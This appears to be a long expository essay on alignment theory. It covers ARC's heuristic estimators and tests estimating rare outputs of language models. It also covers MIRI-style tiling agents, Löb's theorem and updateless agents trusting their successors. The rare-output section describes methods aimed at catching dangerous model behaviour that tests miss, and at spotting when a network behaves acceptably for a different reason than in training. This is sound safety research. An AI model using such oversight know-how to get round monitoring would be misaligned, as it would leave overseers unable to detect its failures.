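By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 1/13.8. Estimating the number of prime pairs x and x + 2 requires the probability that both are prime, which is extremely hard to calculate. The presumption of independence is the rule of multiplying the two probabilities, as if the events were unrelated, until someone notices a relationship between them. Multiplying gives about 1 in 191, or roughly 5,200 pairs below one million.

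The two events are related. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general, which doubles the estimate. Among any three consecutive values of x, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes x + 2 a multiple of 3, so the probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so correcting for 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. The correction for 5 is a factor of 15/16, the one for 7 is 35/36, and the factors for larger primes get closer to 1. Together, the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives 6,900 pairs.

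The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from using the density of primes near one million for all smaller numbers. Letting the density vary as 1/ln x gives about 8,250.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such an estimate can fail. It can be wrong by chance, as when the uncorrected method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 and there are four. A new consideration can also overturn it. The same calculation for x and x + 1 predicts 5,200 pairs of consecutive primes below one million and, with probability 1, infinitely many overall. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probabilities from a heuristic argument account only for chance, so even a probability of 1 can be revised.

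Fermat's last theorem provides a less obvious failure. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, a first heuristic estimate gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. For n = 3, it gives a probability of 1, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million, though none exist. This is because any solution for n = 3 generates further solutions by an algebraic formula, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can't be any large ones.

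Christiano and colleagues think such dramatic reversals are rare. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because they could not rule out their own bias without a formal standard for these arguments.

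### What an estimator should do

A proof checker decides whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted an equivalent for heuristic arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess at the value of Y, written G(Y | Π). It always returns a number, even when Π is empty. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates depends on the arguments people give it.

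They listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from ever being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
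- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. They could state the fourth and sixth only informally, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think".

The difficulty appears even in a small logic circuit. Two AND gates that share an input feed into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each input to the circuit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Treating every gate's inputs as independent gives each AND gate a 1/4 probability of outputting 1, and the circuit a probability of (1/4)(3/4) + (3/4)(1/4) = 3/8. Trying all eight possible inputs shows that the correct probability is 1/4. The estimate is too high because the shared input makes the AND gates tend to agree. An obvious repair is to track correlations between gates as well as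 their individual probabilities. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that does this, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because no estimator could do this. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them. The estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. So someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead an estimator using only valid arguments.

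### Errors that the estimator can't predict

The six properties allow many bad estimators. Eric Neyman found an algorithm for logic circuits that satisfies the second and third, but uninformative arguments change its estimates. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for another property that would rule out such algorithms. They proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

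They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any information about the digits, the estimate for each one is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the total to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

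Now ask the estimator, before it has seen any proof, to guess what its estimate will be after the first one. The answer should be 90, its current estimate. In general, if Π′ is a subset of the arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the error in one estimate be unpredictable even from the estimator's estimates of other quantities.

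Both properties turned out to be hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and copying out the required answer. The properties also constrain only how the estimator estimates its own output, so they are little help in designing one.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a substitute without this self-reference. They took a whole distribution of similar problems and required that the estimator's error average zero over it, and also that the error be uncorrelated with each of several simple predictors X:

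E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0.

When this holds, adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce its average squared error. They called this property accuracy and tested it on two problems.

One problem was to estimate the expected product of many correlated, normally distributed variables. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. The full sum takes too long to compute, but some large parts of it are easy to compute. Christiano and colleagues proved that even combining two of these partial sums into an accurate weighted sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. They conjectured that no other efficient way of combining them is accurate either.

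The other problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix. To compute the permanent exactly, one picks one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplies them together, and adds up the products for every possible choice. There are three simple estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole matrix. Linear regression combines them accurately, but it gives negative results for some matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. A more natural formula multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. It avoids negative results for these matrices but isn't accurate.

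Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong property, partly for these reasons and partly because the choice of distribution is arbitrary. They had no replacement that satisfied them. Two years after the first paper, ARC had a clearer idea of what an estimator must do when it merges arguments, but it still had no general estimator and no adequate definition of a good one.

### Arguments instead of traders

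Logical induction assigns probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic, which no heuristic estimator can yet do well, but ARC's researchers think it solves a different problem. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier formal work on logical uncertainty, including logical induction, had focused on coherence and on learning from past cases. Such a system would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when shown the argument about 1/ln N. It would learn to trust such arguments only after seeing that they led to accurate predictions.

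The 2024 paper makes the same distinction. A logical inductor reasons inductively, giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, whereas Christiano and colleagues want to reason deductively from the structure of the quantity being estimated. In 2022 they thought theories of inductive reasoning might help clarify the standards for judging an estimator. But ARC's papers don't build on the market of traders or the theorems about it, so they are better described as a separate attempt at the 2014 problem than as a continuation of the 2016 result.

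The two kinds of reasoning can lead to the same number. Suppose someone runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. This is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, and Christiano and colleagues admit that it is more convincing than a heuristic argument, which might have missed something. But the test doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way, and it would give the same result if someone scrambled the circuit's design beyond recognition without changing its outputs. A deductive estimate has to find the structure that produces the outputs. Christiano and colleagues could not define this distinction formally. Randomness alone doesn't account for it, because testing a fixed list of random-looking inputs would explain just as little.

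ARC cares about the explanation because it wants to apply estimators to neural networks. A useful fact about a large network may have no proof of manageable length. Interpretability research looks for descriptions of a network's workings that people can understand, and there may not be any. A heuristic argument doesn't have to be certain, and people don't have to be able to understand it as a whole. One proposed use is to detect when a network behaves acceptably on a new input for a different reason than it did in training. Another is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests.

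### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried the second use on three small but real language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text from eight sources, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. For each model and source, they picked 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model very rarely ranks as the most likely next token. The task was to estimate how often the model ranks each of these tokens first.

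The true frequencies lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs. With that budget, plain sampling would almost always find no cases and estimate zero. Even the measured frequencies are rough at the bottom of the range, where 1 in a billion corresponds to about four occurrences.

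They compared two families of methods. One of them, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, samples from those, and then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. One version adjusts each position in the input separately. The other changes whole inputs step by step, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

Activation extrapolation, the other family, doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Its main method records the model's internal state just before the output for a sample of ordinary inputs, and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then applies the presumption of independence, treating the parts as independent and combining every first part with every second part. This turns n real states into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs could in principle yield as many states as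 the 4.3 billion runs used to measure the frequencies. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Both versions of importance sampling did better than the method based on independence, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than the baseline that stood in for plain sampling, which was to guess the best single number for every token. The ranking was similar on four sources of text that Wu and Hilton had set aside until they finalised their methods.

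Heuristic reasoning beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, a more conventional technique. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop heuristic reasoning, because importance sampling fails when the inputs it needs are too hard to find. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton's experiment does not include such a case. It also covers only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

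Other researchers have applied sampling methods to the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same range of probabilities and introduces a new family of scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with probability one in a billion can be broken into nine successive steps that each have probability 1/10. This is progress on the task ARC set, but it doesn't use heuristic arguments.

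### Whether coincidences have reasons

A heuristic estimator can explain a surprising fact only if there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that there is always a reason for an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. For example, in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 seem to outnumber those that leave 1, although one would expect them to be equally common. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation for this pattern, called Chebyshev's bias, but the only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved.

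In 2025 ARC proposed a formal version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about 2ⁿ inputs would violate this. For n = 10 that is roughly a thousand, and the probability of having none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

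The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a reasonably short string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as the explanation. It needn't be a proof, because the program may also accept a few circuits that lack the property. Requiring a proof would make the conjecture much less plausible, since few computer scientists expect every circuit with the property to have a short one.

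The conjecture remains unproved. Hilton wrote that ARC would have to abandon it unless random reversible circuits almost never have the property. He considers it very likely that they almost never do, because this follows from a much stronger assumption about how random these circuits look. He also explained that ARC doesn't expect every unlikely fact to have a reason. About a thousand possibilities can be described in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

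Work outside ARC has extended the conjecture in two directions. The Alignment Forum post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given one further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) moved closer to ARC's intended subject by replacing circuits with neural networks that have random weights. They proved that the outputs of a very wide network are nearly independent exactly when its activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Some common activation functions meet this condition, and others must first be shifted by a constant. Nearly independent outputs give a baseline for judging what would count as a coincidence in a network.

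### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC also adopted a more concrete goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. Its researchers would try to predict a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can, instead of first looking for the right definition of a heuristic estimator. They call the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as the claim that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the network's internal structure should do at least as well. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this principle has led to many concrete technical problems, and ARC's earlier public overviews leave out much of what is now central. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside survey, puts the programme at between one and ten full-time researchers.

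Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the limit, but ARC's methods have to beat a baseline that anyone can run today with the same amount of computing, so tests can show when a method fails.

ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating a network's expected output without running it on any sample inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function to them. In both theory and experiments, the method was substantially more efficient than sampling when the network was wide and its weights were random. The researchers suggest that further work could make training much more efficient where rare events account for most of the loss.

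An untrained network with random weights is probably the most favourable case for the presumption of independence. Training adjusts the weights together to fit the data, which creates dependencies between parts of the network. An estimator for a trained network would have to account for those dependencies, so it would again face the problem of merging arguments, which ARC left open in 2024.

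## Trusting a smarter successor: the Löbian obstacle before and after 2016

A reasoner that estimates unfinished computations well still has to decide whether to let another reasoner act in its place. MIRI's early work on this question assumed agents that act only on proofs. Soares and Fallenstein defended this assumption by pointing out that people already use formal logic where they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent that rewrites itself many times also needs each rewrite to be very reliable. If it rewrites itself a billion times and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about a thousand of them will.

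### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □φ for the sentence "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof relies on three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
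- **Axiom K.** T proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- **Axiom 4.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a self-referential sentence ψ, built so that T proves ψ equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By necessitation and Axiom K, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By Axiom 4, □ψ implies □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
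4. Since T proves □φ → φ, it also proves □ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and by necessitation it proves □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

Suppose a parent agent performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Write S(b) for "action b is safe" and □S(b) for "T proves S(b)". The parent knows that its successor will take b only if □S(b) is true. To conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe, the parent must prove □S(b) → S(b) in T for every action b. But by Löb's theorem, if T proves this for some b, T also proves S(b). So if the parent could use T to approve its successor this way, T would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

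The obstacle appears only when the parent must approve actions it can't foresee. If the parent has already proved S(b) for a particular action b, it doesn't need a general claim about what T proves.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same distinction between permission to perform one particular action and general permission to delegate. It adds that a machine rewriting its own code is in the same position as an agent that delegates. One remedy it considers is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to prove theorems. The equivalent for a self-modifying machine is to restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite. Both remedies remove some of the autonomy the parent wanted its successor to have.

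The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* applies the argument to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, reading □φ as "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". In the logics S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, so □φ → φ holds for every φ. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable. The belief logic KD45 makes the weaker assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction, but it also becomes inconsistent when self-reference is allowed. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency, though a consistent logic of knowledge doesn't by itself give an agent grounds for trusting a successor.

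### A chain that runs out of trust

The simplest workaround is for each agent to trust only a weaker system than its own. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. T1 adds to T0, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and T3 adds them about T2. An agent that starts with T3 can begin a chain of successors:

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Successor it can approve |
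|---|---|---|
| A | T3 | B, which uses T2 |
| B | T2 | C, which uses T1 |
| C | T1 | D, which uses T0 |
| D | T0 | none that acts on proofs in T0 |

D may be much faster and more inventive than A, but its axioms don't allow it to approve another agent like itself. Each agent in the chain also has fewer axioms than its parent, so it can't justify some safe actions that its parent could.

Starting with a theory higher in the sequence only delays the point at which the handovers run out. An agent using T1000 gets a thousand. A system that combines T0, T1, T2 and so on can approve a successor that uses any of them, but that successor uses some particular Tn and has only n handovers left. Indexing the theories by larger infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

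### Tiling agents and the procrastination paradox

In their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for designs without this decline. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, according to the draft's announcement. Tiling agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely. The draft gives two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next one and none has less deductive power than a level fixed at the start.

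One of them, which became known as Herreshoff's waterfall, has each system trust the next one only on a condition. The condition involves a search that never succeeds, such as a search for a contradiction in set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. In outline, the extra axiom of Tn is "if the search hasn't succeeded by step n, then everything that Tn+1 proves is true". Each system can check the first n steps for itself, so each comes to trust the next. The systems stay consistent because none of them can prove that the search will fail forever. For all they can prove, it might succeed at some later step, which would end the chain there and make it an ordinary finite one.

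Consistent systems can still prove false statements, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox (2013) shows. An agent has to make sure that someone presses a button someday. Each day it can press the button itself or leave it to its successor, the next day's version of itself, which acts only on a proof that someone will press it. Because the agent trusts its successor's proofs, it can prove that someone will press the button later if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, although each has a proof that someone will.

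The waterfall is vulnerable to this paradox. Its axioms do not rule out a final step, at which the last agent would have to press the button, but the chain never reaches such a step.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system. The language contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then an agent may accept the corresponding statement about κ − 1. Suppose an agent's goal is to prevent accidents for the next κ steps. After one step, κ − 1 steps remain, and the successor's proofs guarantee that there will be no accidents during those steps. The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way. The paradox doesn't arise because the agent can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case it would have no grounds for leaving the button to another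 agent.

The drawback is that each agent accepts a slightly weaker version of what its successor proves. The agent also plans as if its responsibility ended after some unknown number of steps, κ, although nothing in the world corresponds to that number. Commenters on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* debated whether a chain of such agents is really finite, since some agent might discover that κ is too small to go on. One reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always tile. The post's extension of the method to infinite ordinals turned out to contain an error.

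Another limitation raised in the same discussion is that the agents that provably tiled at that time did not look for the best available action. They were either satisficers, which accept any action they can prove good enough, or meliorisers, which accept any action they can prove better than some fallback plan and so may do little better than that plan.

### Probabilities and a proof assistant

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013) tried replacing proof with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent formal language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. The four researchers proved that a coherent probability assignment P can nevertheless describe itself almost exactly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

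if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An example shows how this avoids paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. For any margin above zero, the reasoner is certain that P(G) lies within that margin of 1/2, but it remains uncertain whether P(G) is below 1/2.

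The proof shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute one. In 2014 Fallenstein also found a version of the procrastination paradox for agents that use this logic. Probability still looked promising because Löb's theorem itself does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, but he had no positive result about tiling.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) took the opposite approach and made the logical version precise enough for software to check. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, they implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof assistant HOL4, a program for writing and verifying formal proofs. They avoided contradicting Löb's theorem by adding an assumption from outside the system, that an extremely large infinite number of a certain kind exists. This allowed them to construct a model of HOL within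 HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in that model, and they arranged for φ to mean the same inside the model as outside it.

With an infinite hierarchy of these assumptions, they could also implement a technique related to parametric polymorphism, intended for programs that replace themselves. This was progress in engineering because it showed that the constructions worked in detail. But the trust still came from axioms that the weaker system could not justify, and the programs still needed certainty about the world, while real agents have only evidence.

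### Limiting the length of proofs

Real agents can't search through infinitely many proofs, so we can limit the length of the proofs we consider. Write □ₖφ for "T proves φ in at most k characters". For any fixed k, a parent can prove □ₖφ → φ by checking every proof that short. Either it finds a proof of φ, in which case it has proved φ, or it verifies that there isn't one, in which case □ₖφ is false. This avoids the obstacle, but the parent has to do all of the successor's reasoning in advance.

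In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. It concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose T proves, for all large k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. So a uniform argument for trusting bounded proofs runs into the same difficulty as one for trusting unlimited proofs.

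Critch applied the result to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs each read the other's source code, search for a proof of limited length that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. If the limits are large enough, both programs find a proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem blocks the parent's argument because it turns a proof of "if this statement is provable, it's true" into a proof of the statement itself. Here the same step lets the two programs cooperate without simulating each other forever.

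### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

In 2016 a different kind of self-trust came out of the theory of logical inductors. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proved that an inductor comes to defer to its own later probabilities. Stating the theorem exactly takes some notation:

- Pₙ(φ) is the probability that the inductor gives φ on day n, and Eₙ is its expectation on that day.
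- φₙ is a sentence for each day, from a list that a program can compute efficiently.
- f(n) is a later day, with f(n) > n. A program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n).
- pₙ is a rational probability for each day, which may depend in an efficient and continuous way on the inductor's probabilities so far.
- δₙ is a positive rational margin for each day, also efficiently computable.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it's false.
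- Iₙ measures how clearly the later probability exceeds pₙ. It is 0 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, rises in a straight line as the excess grows, and is 1 once the excess reaches δₙ.

The self-trust theorem is then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ).

The symbol ≳ means that if the left side is below the right side, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor learned today that it will later give φₙ a probability above 90%, it would already give φₙ a probability of at least about 90%.

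For example, suppose that on day 10 the inductor assigns a 50% chance to its probability for some sentence being clearly above 0.9 on day 1,024, and a 50% chance to it being below 0.9. If the limiting inequality held exactly on day 10, the inductor would have to assign a probability of at least 0.45 to the sentence both being true and having a probability above 0.9 on day 1,024.

The gradual threshold prevents a paradox. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor's probability for this sentence is at most 0.9". Whenever the later probability is above 0.9, the sentence is false, so the left side of the inequality is always 0. The inductor must therefore come to expect that Iₙ will be close to 0, meaning that its later probability won't be noticeably above 0.9. That probability can still be so close to 0.9 that nobody can predict which side it will fall on. With a sharp threshold, a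 tiny excess would count as much as a large one, and the theorem would fail.

The theorem avoids the Löbian obstacle because the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. It only has to ensure that no efficient trader can profit from a predictable difference between its present and later beliefs. Such deference also fits the Vingean principle, since the inductor can defer to a later probability without knowing what it will be.

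### Why self-trust is not tiling

Tiling requires more than this theorem, which holds only in the limit and so gives no assurance about a rewrite on any particular day. The theorem also compares only earlier and later stages of one process. If a parent replaces its reasoning algorithm with a better one, the replacement is a different program, and the theorem doesn't apply to its probabilities.

The theorem also doesn't cover actions that change what is true. It concerns how much confidence to place in a sentence, but the parent must decide whether to build the successor, and that decision may affect whether "there will be no accident next year" is true. To compare its options, the parent must estimate what would follow from an action it won't take, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem.

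Around 2018, Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for logical inductors. His agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, and a known formula assigns a utility to each infinite sequence of choices. The traders in the inductor's market can see the agent's past choices. Eisenstat assumed that the agent learns to value "whatever action I take" as highly as the specific action it will take, even if someone had altered a fixed number of its recent choices. Under this assumption, the agent comes to expect at least as much utility from making its own choices as from letting any other efficient program choose for that number of steps.

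This is far from trusting a smarter agent. The agent trusts itself over rivals that it can simulate, and it can't simulate a smarter successor. The proof replaces "what the program does" with an explicit list of actions, so the rival program's choices can't depend on the inductor's future probabilities. Even if the program only has to respond to a complicated environment, the agent may be unable to produce that list.

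The fixed number of steps also matters, because trust over many steps depends on trust at each one, and an inductor's beliefs satisfy the required equalities only approximately. An agent may believe that a long plan is excellent and still not begin it, because its small doubts about its own future choices add up. The exposition of Eisenstat's proof compares the agent to a swimmer who would reach a distant island if he swam without pause, but who stays on shore because he isn't quite sure, for each stroke, that he'll take the next.

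A second attempt, *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, avoids long chains by having an expected-utility maximiser look only one step ahead. On each turn, the agent picks an action and also a program to make its next decision. The argument makes four assumptions:

- The agent values "I take an action" as highly as the particular action it will take.
- The environment is fair, so that learning that the agent itself chose an action isn't bad news about what the action will achieve.
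- The agent can work out what a rival program would do next and copy the move.
- The agent's present estimate of utility, given some fact, equals its present expectation of its next estimate, given the same fact.

If these conditions hold on every turn and an expected-utility maximiser keeps its current design whenever there is a tie, it will go on choosing expected-utility maximisers forever.

The copying assumption removes a common reason for self-modification. In the post's example, an environment rewards the hamster dance, and the agent is fairly sure of the steps but not certain, while another program always gets them right. An agent that can't work out the program's next move may do best to turn itself into that program. Under the copying assumption, the agent can work out the move, so it makes the move itself and keeps its own way of deciding. But the assumption fails for a successor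 that is useful because its moves are hard to work out, so the argument still doesn't justify handing control to that successor.

Causal decision theory can violate the assumption about particular actions. Suppose an agent using it plays matching pennies against an opponent that predicts its every move. After each loss, the agent calculates that the other choice would have won, so it learns to expect 1/2 from heads and 1/2 from tails. But it also learns to expect 0 from "whatever I choose", because it always loses.

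The post's author called the proof unsatisfactory. It needs exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. It also fails if the agent explores, but without exploration the agent's estimates for actions it never takes can become nonsensical. A commenter objected to the last assumption, arguing that inductors don't become certain of every true sentence. The author replied that the proof needs the assumption only for facts the agent can settle by the next turn, but later became less confident that it holds even for those. It was also unclear how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox.

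### Updateless agents that leave themselves alone

By late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He had no funding for the project and was looking for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought that results about probabilities could be strong enough, and that it was better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that every action was safe. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

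One correspondent suggested an easier target than full self-modification, an AI that learns and becomes very capable while some level of its learning algorithm stays fixed. Demski answered that when people don't understand the learned algorithm, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. If so, keeping the outer algorithm fixed would not remove the problem of trust.

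In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another, relative to some set of modifications it could make to the other, if it doesn't prefer to make any of them. A set of properties tiles when an agent trusts its later selves even though it could make modifications that remove those properties. This definition of trust also covers people trusting an AI, and an AI that lets people decide whether to shut it down.

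They applied it to updateless decision theory (UDT) because of a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that judges by its current information refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself into one that pays. A UDT agent pays even after the coin lands heads, so it has no reason to modify itself.

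UDT 1.1, one of two versions of UDT, chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues proved that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, provided that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any such policy, another behaves identically without self-modification and is therefore equally good. The result involves hardly any trust in a successor, because UDT 1.1 has already made every decision in a single calculation.

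UDT 1.0 works out its response to each observation separately, so it has to depend on decisions it hasn't yet made and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it presses red. An agent with this weakness would want to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

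The paper's main theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by assumption. Take an agent that can rewire itself now so that it will later do b, where each rewiring can fix only one later response and can't force further rewiring. The argument then compares five expected utilities:

1. By a fairness assumption, rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then doing b anyway.
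2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action later.
3. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than acting now and later doing "whatever the calculation of the best combination selects", even though the agent doesn't know what that is.
4. The agent expects its ordinary decision procedure to select the same later action.
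5. The agent knows that it will follow its ordinary procedure, so this is worth the same as the best action now that involves no rewiring.

Rewiring is therefore never strictly better. The agent concludes this from the nature of its decision procedure, without predicting its later action. MIRI asked for this kind of reasoning in 2014.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that this nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. "No strict preference" allows indifference, so an agent could still modify itself when it saw nothing to gain or lose. Demski and colleagues describe the results as mathematical sketches and think that tiling theorems are still far from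 yielding practical advice.

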